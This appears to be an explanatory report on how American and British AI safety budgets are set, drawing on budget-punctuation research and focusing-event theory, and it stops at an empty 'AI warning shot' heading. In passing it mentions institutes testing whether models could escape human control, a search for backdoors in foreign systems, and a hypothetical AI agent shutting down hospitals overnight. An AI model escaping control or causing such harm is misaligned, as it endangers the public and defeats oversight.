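# What moves government AI safety budgets from slow drift to sudden jumps

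## How governments set budgets, and what counts as AI safety spending

AI safety spending is public money for testing, understanding and controlling the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), not for building or using it. Britain and the United States both announced institutes for this work in November 2023, and these remain the clearest examples. Both institutes are small, and the American one gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

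Political scientists who study budgets have long noticed that most programmes get roughly what they got the year before, and that once in a while a programme gets several times as much. They explain the usual pattern with incrementalism, the theory that each year's budget is last year's with a small adjustment. A punctuation is a change far larger than a programme's usual yearly adjustments. Whether AI safety could see one, and what might set it off, depends a good deal on who has to agree, in what order, and how long the money takes to arrive.

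### One programme's money through an American budget year

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce.

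The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Work on each budget starts long before the fiscal year does, so several are in progress at once. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in 2026 the executive branch was reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money, Congress was working on the 2027 budget, and NIST was preparing its 2028 request for the Department of Commerce. An official alarmed by an AI incident in July 2026 could perhaps still use the 2028 request to ask for money to respond, but the money would arrive in October 2027 at the earliest, fifteen months after the incident.

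Commerce then sends the request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Congress created this step in 1921 with a law that required agencies to send their requests to the President, and the President to send Congress a single consolidated one (Saturno 2023, *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process*). OMB consolidates the requests and can trim or enlarge them to suit the administration's priorities. The President's budget influences Congress but does not bind it. For 2027, the President asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

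Only Congress can then fund the request, which it does through an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit a definite sum to a definite purpose for a limited time. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) describes the steps. The House and the Senate each have an Appropriations Committee with 12 subcommittees, and each subcommittee writes one of the year's 12 regular bills. It studies the President's request, questions agency officials at hearings, and amends a draft from its chair. The full committee reviews the bill before the whole chamber votes. In the Senate, a minority can delay a bill by extended debate, which normally takes 60 votes to end. The two chambers must pass identical text, so they either appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise or exchange amendments until they agree. The President then signs or vetoes the bill.

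Congress funds CAISI through the spending bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and Related Agencies. The subcommittee that writes each spending bill normally has a ceiling on its total, so CAISI competes most directly with other programs in the same bill, including the FBI, federal prisons, weather satellites and NASA. Military AI is funded in a separate bill, and no subcommittee can move that money to CAISI by itself.

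Appropriations acts mostly give lump sums to broad accounts, so a programme as small as CAISI barely shows in the bill. The 2026 act gave NIST's research account about $1.25 billion. The detail is in an explanatory statement that the committees negotiate alongside the text. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the 2026 statement as directing "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to work through CAISI. Such statements generally lack the force of law unless the act incorporates them, though Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow them anyway. In principle, then, changing one sentence in the statement could triple CAISI's money at the expense of the rest of NIST, without altering any total in the bill.

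### The base, and what happens when Congress is late

Everyone in this chain argues from the base, the amount a programme received last year. The bill that funds CAISI shows the effect. For 2026 the administration asked for $67.4 billion, a cut of 18.2 per cent, and the Senate committee proposed $83.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of Congress. The act that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 provided $82.6 billion, 0.2 per cent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). For 2027 the President asked for a 9 per cent cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81.1 billion, again close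 to the 2026 amount.

A budget's total can stay stable while the spending within it shifts, and it can also jump when regular programmes barely grow. NIST's budget appears to have risen by 60 per cent in 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but nearly all of the increase went to earmarks (local projects chosen by individual members of Congress). Without them, NIST's figures show growth of about 2 per cent.

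The January signature came almost four months into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. Such delays are normal. Since 1977 Congress has finished all its regular spending bills on time for only four fiscal years, most recently 1997. When it is late, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies at or near last year's rate. Most of these resolutions also forbid agencies to start new programmes. Before fiscal 2018, the Pentagon identified about 75 weapons programmes that the ban would delay, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress can write in exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies, but someone has to get each one included.

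The 2027 bill illustrates all of these points. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). On 1 September the House cleared a stopgap running to 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). At the end of November neither chamber had completed work on the 12 regular bills. Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). The White House had sent Congress a list of extra requests to attach, including missile defence and firefighting.

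CAISI doesn't get its increase during a stopgap unless Congress grants it an exception, and stopgaps sometimes last the whole year. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* lists four such cases since 2000, and the latest, in 2025, covered all 12 appropriations bills. In such a year, an agency's budget is largely its base. If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, funding lapses and the affected agencies have to stop most of their work.

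Congress can provide money faster through a supplemental appropriation, which it votes on top of the yearly budget, typically for something urgent and unforeseen such as a hurricane or a military operation. Agencies can usually commit the money as soon as the President signs the bill, and in recent practice these bills have mostly skipped the committees' line-by-line drafting sessions. Congress often attaches them to a stopgap or regular spending bill. This route is attractive for a programme with a base budget of $10 million, because its supporters can argue from the size of the emergency, and last year's figure matters less.

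### Permission to spend is a different law

An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme. It may name a sum that Congress is then allowed to appropriate, but agencies can't spend that money until Congress appropriates it, which it doesn't have to do. News reports about Congress and AI often concern authorisations, which are easy to mistake for funding.

In June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Had it passed, the headline "$100 million for AI safety" would have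 been fair but misleading, because under the chambers' rules an authorised sum only sets a ceiling on later appropriations.

Congress can also fund a programme before authorising it. House and Senate rules presume that authorisation comes first, but without it, the appropriation itself gives permission to spend the money. CAISI, for example, has been receiving money while the bill to write it into law is still pending.

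### The British route

In Britain, the Treasury, which is the finance ministry, mostly decides how much departments can spend. Every few years it holds a spending review, in which it negotiates with each department and fixes spending limits for several years. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. Between reviews, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who heads the Treasury, can adjust these plans at the yearly Budget. Each department divides its own allowance, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) has to persuade its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to fund it. For anything large, the Treasury has to be persuaded too.

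Parliament has to approve the spending, but it votes on the government's estimates more or less as they stand. Only ministers may propose expenditure. Members of Parliament can move to reduce an estimate but not to increase one, so a British counterpart to Obernolte could not offer an amendment multiplying AISI's budget by five. The Commons last rejected an estimate in 1919, over a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor.

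For urgent needs the Treasury holds a reserve, and it can ask Parliament for more through supplementary estimates during the year. These serve the same purpose as supplemental appropriations in Washington, but far fewer people can refuse them. Political scientists call the difficulty of getting past all the votes and vetoes institutional friction. By that measure, a sudden increase looks easier in Britain, because a prime minister and a chancellor who agree can find money in weeks. That doesn't mean they often do. One gatekeeper who habitually refuses can keep a budget as flat as a dozen committees can, and a programme that does badly in a multi-year review may be stuck with the result for years.

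### What the two institutes do

AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models, sometimes before companies release them. Its staff try to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it could escape human control, and how easily users can defeat its safeguards. AISI also pays outside researchers to work on these problems.

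CAISI's job overlaps with this but focuses more on national interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in the latter. Its last listed task is to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is hard to describe as safety work under any definition.

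### Where the boundaries run

A workable rule is to count spending as AI safety spending if it pays for examining or restraining AI systems themselves. Spending on things an AI system might be used to attack would then belong to another field, even if it is useful.

General cyber defence does not count as AI safety spending. Governments were paying to secure their networks long before anyone worried about AI, and a patched hospital server resists human intruders as well as automated ones. Cyber defence budgets are also so large that including them would obscure the AI safety figure. Money to measure how well a model can break into computers, or to stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment, does count. Buying AI tools to find flaws in government software is a use of AI, so it is excluded.

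For biosecurity, the same rule excludes vaccine stockpiles and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, but includes tests of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a similar test for chemistry, DualChem, which Scale AI published to help government agencies judge the risk of models in that field. Excluding DNA screening keeps the category clearly defined, even though screening might well reduce the danger from AI-assisted attackers more than another round of model tests would.

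Spending on AI standards is harder to classify, because the same people may write a method for detecting dangerous behaviour one month and a guide to help firms adopt AI the next. In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, as the NIST AI Consortium. Its work now includes promoting American AI technology, according to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute. A strict count of NIST's AI safety money for 2026 would include only CAISI's $10 million. A broad count would start from the $55 million for AI research and measurement, which is more than five times as much. Anyone who switched from the strict count to the broad one between one year and the next could therefore report a large increase in spending that never happened.

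Research grants are the hardest spending to classify. Obernolte's committee also approved a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. He described its purpose as helping them develop "safe and trustworthy AI", and some of them will, but others will use the same machines to make models more capable. Sometimes the same research does both. For example, training models on human feedback made them better at following instructions, which helped with control and also helped turn them into products people would pay for. The least bad solution is probably to count a grant programme only when its stated main purpose is safety, and to leave out shared computing.

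It makes sense to count all of CAISI's budget as AI safety spending, because most of the tasks on NIST's list involve testing AI systems or setting standards for their security. Safety is not its only purpose, though. NIST's case for the 2027 increase starts with accelerating American innovation and market dominance, then turns to cyber, chemical and biological threats. An institute's work is a better guide than its name, especially when, like CAISI, it has had three names in three years.

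### When an increase counts as large

Our working test for a large reallocation is that spending at least triples within two budget years and reaches at least $100 million a year.

The absolute amount is included because a small programme can double without affecting anything else. Doubling a $10 million programme would take about one part in eight thousand of the bill that funds CAISI, and a committee could find that much without a serious argument. Raising it to $100 million would take an extra $90 million, which is more than a tenth of what NIST's laboratory programmes received in 2026. Unless the subcommittee's ceiling also rose, someone else funded by the bill would lose money and fight the cut.

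The multiple is needed because an increase of $100 million is routine for big programmes. For example, the President's 2027 request would add $551 million, a rise of 47 per cent, to the Census Bureau's account for periodic censuses, but this increase was predictable because a national census is due in 2030. The two-year window allows for late bills and stopgaps, which can push a decision taken in one budget year into the next.

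Only money actually provided counts, at its yearly rate, so a British announcement of £400 million over four years would count as £100 million a year. Requests and authorisations do not count. The requested increase for CAISI, to about two and a half times its base, would fail both conditions even if Congress granted it in full. Obernolte's $100 million would have met both if Congress had appropriated the whole sum in time.

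The thresholds are a matter of judgement and produce some odd results in borderline cases. A programme that went from $60 million to $170 million would fail the test, while one that went from $30 million to $100 million would pass despite gaining less money. A new programme has no base to multiply, so only the $100 million threshold applies.

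## What decades of budget data show

Incrementalism began as a claim about how officials make decisions. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that nobody can compare every possible policy against every goal, so officials compare the current policy with a few slightly different ones. In 1964 Aaron Wildavsky applied the argument to budgets. The officials he described treated an agency's existing budget as settled, argued over any increase, and expected each agency to get a fair share of overall growth.

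Two years later Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned this into equations. In the simplest version, an agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it received last year, and Congress grants a fixed fraction of what the agency asks for, with a random disturbance at each step:

request this year = β × appropriation last year + random term

appropriation this year = α × request this year + random term

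Suppose an agency asks each year for 10 per cent more than its previous budget (β = 1.10) and Congress trims the request by 5 per cent (α = 0.95). The budget then grows by 4.5 per cent a year, because 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. These values are invented, but equations of this form fitted the records of many American civilian agencies well.

Last year's budget predicts this year's under nearly any theory, since few agencies are abolished or triple their budgets in a single year. The good fit therefore does little to support one theory over another. *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending* (Breunig, Koski and Mortensen, 2009) recounts that critics were already questioning the measurements and methods in the 1970s.

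John Padgett found a sharper test in 1980 by working out what incrementalism implies about the changes themselves. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) write the starting point as

P_t = P_{t−1} + e_t

Policy today (P_t) is policy yesterday (P_{t−1}) plus an adjustment (e_t). Each year's adjustment reflects more influences than anyone can list, such as a lobby, a tax shortfall or a hearing that went badly. If these influences are numerous and independent and no single one dominates, the central limit theorem implies that their sum will tend towards a bell-shaped normal distribution, even if none of them is normally distributed individually. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgeting in Authoritarian and Democratic Brazil* (Rey, Epp and Baumgartner, 2015) explains that the government must also combine the influences without bias.

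This form of incrementalism allows changes of any size but makes big ones extremely rare. On a normal curve, about two-thirds of changes lie within one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the average, and only about one in 16,000 lies more than four standard deviations away.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) open with a case that doesn't fit a pattern of gradual change. In August 1950 President Truman signed reforms that raised Social Security benefits by 77 per cent, covered far more people and lowered the required contributions. One such case proves little, since even a normal distribution includes an occasional extreme value, so a proper test needs thousands of changes.

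### The 2009 budget law

In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues ran the test on national and local budgets from seven Western democracies: the United States, Canada, Britain, Belgium, Denmark, France and Germany.

Researchers split a government's budget into categories such as air transport or health research, correct for inflation, and calculate each category's percentage change from one year to the next. Then they pool the changes from all categories and years and count how many fall into each size band. A single year's budget has too few categories to show how the changes are distributed, so Breunig (2006), in *The More Things Change, the More Things Stay the Same*, combined five years at a time. In his Danish data, the median programme grew by 1.4 per cent between 1985 and 1986, while energy and environment lost more than 20 per cent and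 the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13 per cent.

Breunig, Koski and Mortensen pooled 3,286 changes in 60 US budget categories between 1947 and 2006. They did the same with 832 changes in Denmark's budget between 1971 and 2003. They measured each category as a share of the total budget, so a category that grew as fast as the total counted as unchanged. In both countries, they found about three times as many small changes as a normal curve would predict, but fewer medium ones and more rises of 50 per cent or more.

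Jones, Baumgartner and their co-authors describe this shape with a power function, y = ax^b, where x is the size of a change, y is how often changes that large occur, and a sets the overall scale. The exponent b is negative because bigger changes are rarer. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + b log x, a straight line with slope b, so a researcher can plot frequency against size on logarithmic axes and check whether the points fall on a line.

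The exponent b determines how quickly budget changes become rarer as they get larger. Changes twice as large are half as common if b is −1, and a quarter as common if b is −2. Going from 10 per cent to 80 per cent takes three doublings, so an 80 per cent change is one-eighth as common as a 10 per cent change when b is −1 and one sixty-fourth as common when b is −2. An exponent closer to zero therefore means more punctuation.

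On a normal curve, each doubling in the size of a budget rise reduces its likelihood by a far larger factor than the last. With a standard deviation of 10 per cent, rises above 20 per cent are about 7 times rarer than rises above 10 per cent. Rises above 40 per cent are about 700 times rarer than rises above 20 per cent, and rises above 80 per cent are about 50 billion times rarer than rises above 40 per cent.

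Jones and colleagues found that the power function held under parliamentary and presidential systems and at different levels of government. The "law" describes only the shape of the curve, and its constants vary between countries and institutions. The variation seems to follow formal institutions. Britain's budget, which few people can block, was much less punctuated than those of the United States and Belgium, though Rey, Epp and Baumgartner call this finding tentative because it rests on seven countries. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones.

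In most systems, increases were also more punctuated than cuts. Some of that difference may come from how percentage changes are calculated, since a budget can rise by any percentage but cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. For example, a programme that doubles and then returns to its original size records a 100 per cent increase followed by a 50 per cent cut.

Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, finds much the same pattern of slow drift and sudden jumps in the American budget as a whole, in its 17 major categories and in about 60 smaller ones. Total federal spending has been remarkably stable since 1947, but by his account the detailed categories within it have jumped as often in that time as the total has since 1791. Stable total spending is therefore poor evidence that individual programmes have stable budgets.

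### Kurtosis and L-kurtosis

Kurtosis summarizes this kind of shape in one number. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance (the average squared deviation).

In a hypothetical ten-year example, programme A's budget stays flat for eight years, rises by 10 in one year and falls by 10 in another. Programme B's budget changes every year, by +1, −1, +3, −3, +4, −4, +5, −5, +7 and −7. The squared changes add up to 200 for each programme, so both have a variance of 20. The fourth powers of A's changes average 2,000, and dividing that by 20² gives a kurtosis of 5. B's average 672.8, which gives a kurtosis of about 1.7. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. A's kurtosis is higher than B's because all its change happens in two years instead of being spread over ten.

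Kurtosis does not depend on the absolute size of the jumps. If all of A's changes were a hundred times larger, its kurtosis would still be 5.

The fourth powers let one extreme value or clerical error dominate the result. Most budget researchers therefore prefer L-kurtosis, which the statistician Jonathan Hosking set out in 1990 and which uses sorted values instead of powers. L-kurtosis is a ratio. To get the numerator, researchers sort four randomly drawn changes and subtract three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the largest and the smallest. They average the result over all possible draws and divide by four. The denominator is half the average gap between two randomly drawn changes. Programme A scores 1, the maximum, and programme B scores just below 0. A normal curve scores 0.123.

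L-kurtosis also works on small samples, so it can be used to score a single budget category, which may have only 30 or so yearly changes on record.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes* (Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues, 2017) reports both ordinary kurtosis and L-kurtosis for Brazil. When Freedom House, an organisation that grades political rights, changed the country's rating from "partly free" to "free", ordinary kurtosis rose from 87 to 231 while L-kurtosis fell from 0.354 to 0.321.

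In the table, the Danish and American scores come from Breunig, Koski and Mortensen, and the others from Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues. Small gaps between one team's scores and the other's mean little, because the two teams prepared their data differently.

| Budget | Years | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, for comparison | | 0.123 |
| Denmark | 1971–2003 | 0.43 |
| United States | 1947–2006 | 0.49 |
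| Brazil, partly free | 1972–85, 1995–2001 | 0.354 |
| Brazil, free | 2002–10 | 0.321 |
| Russia, partly free | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Russia, not free | 2004–06, 2010–14 | 0.515 |
| Turkey, partly free | 1970–72, 1979–2004 | 0.706 |
| Turkey, free | 1973–78 | 0.657 |
| Malta, British rule | 1827–1921 | 0.652 |
| Malta, colonial self-government | 1922–36 | 0.569 |
| Malta, independent | 2001–11 | 0.483 |

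Every budget in the table is far more punctuated than a normal curve.

### Small bases and shifting labels

Bookkeeping may explain the jumps. A small programme's budget can multiply with little new money, and a change of definition can look like growth, as when a count of NIST's AI funding switches from a strict definition to a broad one.

Researchers have addressed both problems. The Policy Agendas Project, which supplies the American data, recalculated the whole series back to 1947 under one set of definitions. Baumgartner and colleagues left out any year in which a category changed its meaning. They also checked whether changes from small starting amounts distorted the results. In Malta's democratic years the result depended heavily on tiny items, so they dropped everything under €1 million. The scores for Russia, Turkey and Brazil held up under similar checks.

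With these answers, the general pattern holds, but it is harder to apply to AI safety. CAISI's $10 million would barely change the total for any of the 60 American categories. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen also omit any case in which a category received nothing the year before, so the creation of a wholly new programme, often its biggest funding increase, never appears in the data as a separate jump.

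### Differences between kinds of spending

Pooling also hides how much budget categories differ. When Breunig and colleagues scored each category separately, the American scores ranged from about 0.20 to more than 0.65, and the Danish scores from below 0.12 to more than 0.60. The low end of the Danish range means that at least one category behaves much as Padgett's version of incrementalism predicts.

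When 12 spending categories were matched across the two countries for 1971 to 2003, their order by how jumpy their budgets were was similar in both, with a rank correlation of 0.52, or 0.65 without transport (1 would mean identical orderings). Agriculture and defence were jumpier in both countries, and education, health and international affairs were calmer. The legal type of spending explained almost nothing, since American programmes whose cost follows from standing law, such as pensions, and those that Congress votes on each year both scored 0.48.

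Disaster relief surprisingly ranks among the least punctuated American budget categories, presumably because its budget swings so often that a big swing is not unusual. L-kurtosis identifies programmes whose budgets change little for years and then jump, so it can miss programmes whose budgets are always volatile.

Breunig, Koski and Mortensen conclude that something about the subject of the spending matters, but they do not claim to know what. It could be how interest groups line up, or how much the public cares. AI safety spending might behave more like defence spending if governments treat it as security, or more like health spending if they treat it as research, but the study's results do not show which is more likely.

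### Is a power function the right curve?

The exact curve matters most for very large changes. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen compared American budgets with other records of political activity and found that budgets fitted a Pareto curve, which is a power function, while all the other records fitted a double exponential. Both curves have a sharp peak and fat tails, but the tails of a double exponential thin out faster. Each extra 10 percentage points of change reduces the frequency by the same proportion, whereas under a power function the size of the change has to double to do that. The double exponential would therefore usually give much lower odds that a budget will triple.

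Researchers still disagree about whether L-kurtosis is the best measure of punctuation, a recent dispute that Workman and Thomas (2024) take up. One alternative is the Gini coefficient, commonly used for income inequality, which here measures how unequally a programme's total change is divided among the years. It is 0.80 for programme A and 0.28 for programme B, so it agrees with L-kurtosis in this simple case. Another option is to fit a generalised Pareto curve to only the largest changes. This suits a question about sudden jumps well, because L-kurtosis combines information about the extremes with information about how little budgets change in quiet years.

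Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, challenges what researchers infer from the shape of the distribution of budget changes. Padgett's derivation assumes that the demands on government vary by about the same amount in every period. If they don't, a government could respond to every demand in exact proportion and still have budget changes with a standard deviation of 5 per cent in nine years out of ten and 30 per cent in the tenth. Each year's changes would follow a normal curve, but the pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 19. Desmarais examined one possible input, a major opinion survey question, and found that the spread of answers did vary over time.

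Many researchers take the pattern of small budget changes and occasional large jumps as evidence that governments ignore problems for years and then overreact. But governments that respond in proportion to the demands on them could produce the same pattern if those demands change unevenly. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the demands as well as the budgets, which is much harder.

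### Beyond rich democracies, and since 2020

Almost all the early evidence came from Western democracies, but later studies show that the pattern is not a by-product of elections and parliaments. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner cite earlier work that found highly punctuated budgets in Hong Kong and South Africa, and Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues found them under every regime in the four countries they studied.

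In all four countries, L-kurtosis scores show that budgets were less punctuated in the freer period, even though autocrats face fewer people who can stop them from adjusting budgets. The researchers attribute this to the better information that a free press and elections provide. The differences are modest, though, and Brazil's depends on the choice of measure. Russia's "not free" years were also less punctuated than Turkey's "free" ones, so a country's political freedom is a poor predictor of how much its budget jumps.

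Newer studies have repeated the main finding. Cavalieri (2025), in *The shape of the budget. European countries' public expenditure through crises*, analysed European national budgets from 1995 to 2022 and found a punctuated pattern in every country. The eurozone debt crisis drove large cuts, but the effect of Covid-19 appeared negligible.

*Budget Punctuations in Czech Local Government* (Sedmihradská and Bakoš, 2025) did find a Covid effect. It compared the budgets councils first approved, the budgets as amended during the year, and actual spending. Punctuations became more common at the amendment stage in 2020, and again in 2022 when refugees arrived from Ukraine. The two studies look at different levels of government, and emergency money tends to appear first in mid-year amendments, so both may be right. Sedmihradská and Bakoš also found more punctuations in allocations than in actual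 spending, so a sudden change in a programme's allocation can overstate the change in what the programme does.

### How often budgets leap

The best available picture of changes in American budget categories is Baumgartner's histogram of almost 4,000 yearly changes between 1947 and 2008. The vast majority fall between −5 and +15 per cent. Some increases are so large that he groups all the extreme ones into a single bar at +150 per cent to keep the graph readable.

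If annual budget changes followed a normal curve centred on +5 per cent, with about two-thirds of them between −5 and +15 per cent, a rise above 50 per cent would occur about once in 290,000 changes. For a budget with 60 categories, that is once in nearly 5,000 years. Real budgets have such rises far more often. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen report that they are more common than a normal curve implies but don't give a rate. The Policy Agendas data are public, so anyone who needs a rate for a particular threshold can calculate it from them.

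Baumgartner counts 197 yearly changes in the total federal budget since 1791. The budget rose by more than 150 per cent five times, or about once in 40 years, and fell by more than half three times. When war broke out in 1812, spending rose by 148 per cent, just under that threshold, from $134 million to $332 million in 2010 dollars. Many of the biggest shifts seem to have come from wars, and no war since 1947 has moved the total in the same way, so the rate of one in 40 is a poor guide to any programme today.

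The working test for a large reallocation, a tripling in two budget years, is stricter than most of what this research counts as a punctuation. Breunig treats the 13 per cent rise for two Danish ministries as a large shift. To meet the test, a programme must grow by an average of 73 per cent a year. One that grew by 15 per cent in both years, the top of Baumgartner's central peak, would be only 32 per cent larger. The data make it reasonable to expect that some programmes will triple, but that the great majority will fall far short of the required growth rate in any given year.

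### What a histogram leaves out

Pooling yearly budget changes discards their order. Shuffling a programme's changes would not alter its exponent or its L-kurtosis. Four consecutive yearly rises of 30 per cent therefore look the same in these measures as four such rises scattered over several decades.

In 2024 Segal and Baumgartner restored the chronological order of budget changes by grouping them into runs. Almost 65 per cent of the changes belonged to runs of four years or more, and these long runs had the same high kurtosis as the short ones. Among the growing runs, 21 per cent produced 80 per cent of the total increase, and a small group that they call "super-trends" accounted for a large share of overall change. A programme can therefore become several times larger without a very large increase in any single year. At 30 per cent a year, it would triple in a little over four years but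 still fail the two-year test.

Even with the order restored, the figures don't show why a run or a jump starts when it does. Truman had been urging his Social Security reforms for years before he signed them. The 77 per cent rise in benefits would look the same in a histogram whether it followed a disaster, a long campaign or a change in who controlled the bill, so the histogram can't show why Congress acted in 1950 and not in 1947.

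## The view that shocks open the purse

The most familiar explanation for a sudden budget increase is that something terrible happened and the government paid to stop it happening again. Political scientists call such an occurrence a focusing event. John Kingdon, who introduced the term in 1984, used it loosely for a crisis, a symbol that catches on or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in 1997, as quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). By his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals possible harm, the harm affects an identifiable place or group of people, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

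That last condition matters because officials usually hear about a problem before the public does, and can study it, play it down or leave it to a successor. When they learn of it at the same time as voters, they have to respond before they have worked out what to say. Birkland writes "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

The definition excludes some very large disasters. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland himself, conclude that Covid-19 does not meet it, even though it dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm spread over months and across the world. By the same reasoning, a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud would not be a focusing event, however much it cost, but an AI agent shutting down a city's hospitals overnight probably would be.

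### From event to money

In an ordinary year, advocates of a small programme struggle to get attention, and people who would lose from a change can easily block it because few others are watching. A shock attracts journalists, and then officials who don't want to seem idle. Groups that already cared about the problem gain members, donations and invitations to testify. People look for a cause and usually find a failure, such as a missed inspection. Someone then proposes a remedy with a price, and legislators can vote for it.

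This would explain why spending jumps instead of rising gradually. After a disaster, last year's budget looks like part of what went wrong, so the usual argument for staying close to it loses its force. Opponents can still vote against an increase or veto it, but they have to explain why in public.

In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland names the conditions that make this sequence more likely: media attention, a problem that matters to much of the public, organised advocates, and existing policy ideas.

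Kingdon's theory explains why the ideas have to exist beforehand. He described three largely separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, proposals developed by specialists, and politics, which covers elections, interest groups and the national mood. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can join all three by presenting their proposal as the answer to a problem that politicians want to solve. Statistics alone seldom open a window, because problems "need a little push". According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found that crises were more important in transport than in health, and that they mostly reinforced concerns officials already had.

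The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the best example. When the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill law for fourteen years. Birkland credits the spill with ending the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in August 1990. Congress had also created a national clean-up fund in 1986 without giving it any revenue, and a tax on oil began to fill it only after the spill. The spill was widely televised, the proposals had been circulating for years, and few politicians wanted to be seen defending an oil company.

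### Birkland's comparisons

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes and hurricanes are both natural and can both wreck a city, but they produced different politics. Earthquakes had a cohesive community of experts who pressed for mitigation (measures taken in advance to reduce damage, such as stronger building codes). Hurricanes had no comparable group, and the debate about them was mostly about relief.

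The difference shows in news coverage. Birkland counted *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002 and found 376 about hurricanes and 345 about earthquakes. Only 13 of the hurricane stories appeared when there was no hurricane to report, compared with 210 of the earthquake stories. When a disaster had struck, 16 per cent of the earthquake stories discussed mitigation, compared with 4 per cent of the hurricane stories. An organised group of experts seems to keep a subject in the news between events and change what people discuss when one occurs, although the counts can't separate the experts' influence from the nature of the hazard. Forecasters can track a hurricane hour by hour, which gives reporters plenty to cover besides mitigation.

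Even the better-organised field got little money for prevention. A 1988 law let the federal government add mitigation money equal to 10 per cent of certain repair grants after a disaster. From 1988 to mid-1996, this provision's spending was less than 2 per cent of that on general disaster relief. Congress later raised the percentage twice, but most of the money still arrived only after a disaster. Birkland cites an estimate that each dollar spent on mitigation yields four dollars in benefits. He attributes the neglect to the much greater political rewards for immediate and plentiful relief.

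Unlike storms, oil spills and nuclear accidents involve a company to blame, but that didn't guarantee a result. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened the country at least as much as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did, yet it led to less concrete results. The damage was inside a building, where nobody could film it, and the industry's supporters could argue that the containment had worked, while nobody could make a similar claim about a beach covered in oil.

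Aviation disasters, which Birkland took up in the later book, led to funding more readily. They are sudden, the victims are ordinary travellers, and a government agency is already responsible for preventing the next one. But the funding can be based on a mistaken explanation. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb. A White House commission recommended better screening and Congress paid for machines to detect explosives, but investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank.

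Some shocking events lead to little change. School shootings in the United States each draw intense attention, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change policy. Each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to keep the other side's account out, so the attention can make a deadlock worse.

### The AI warning shot

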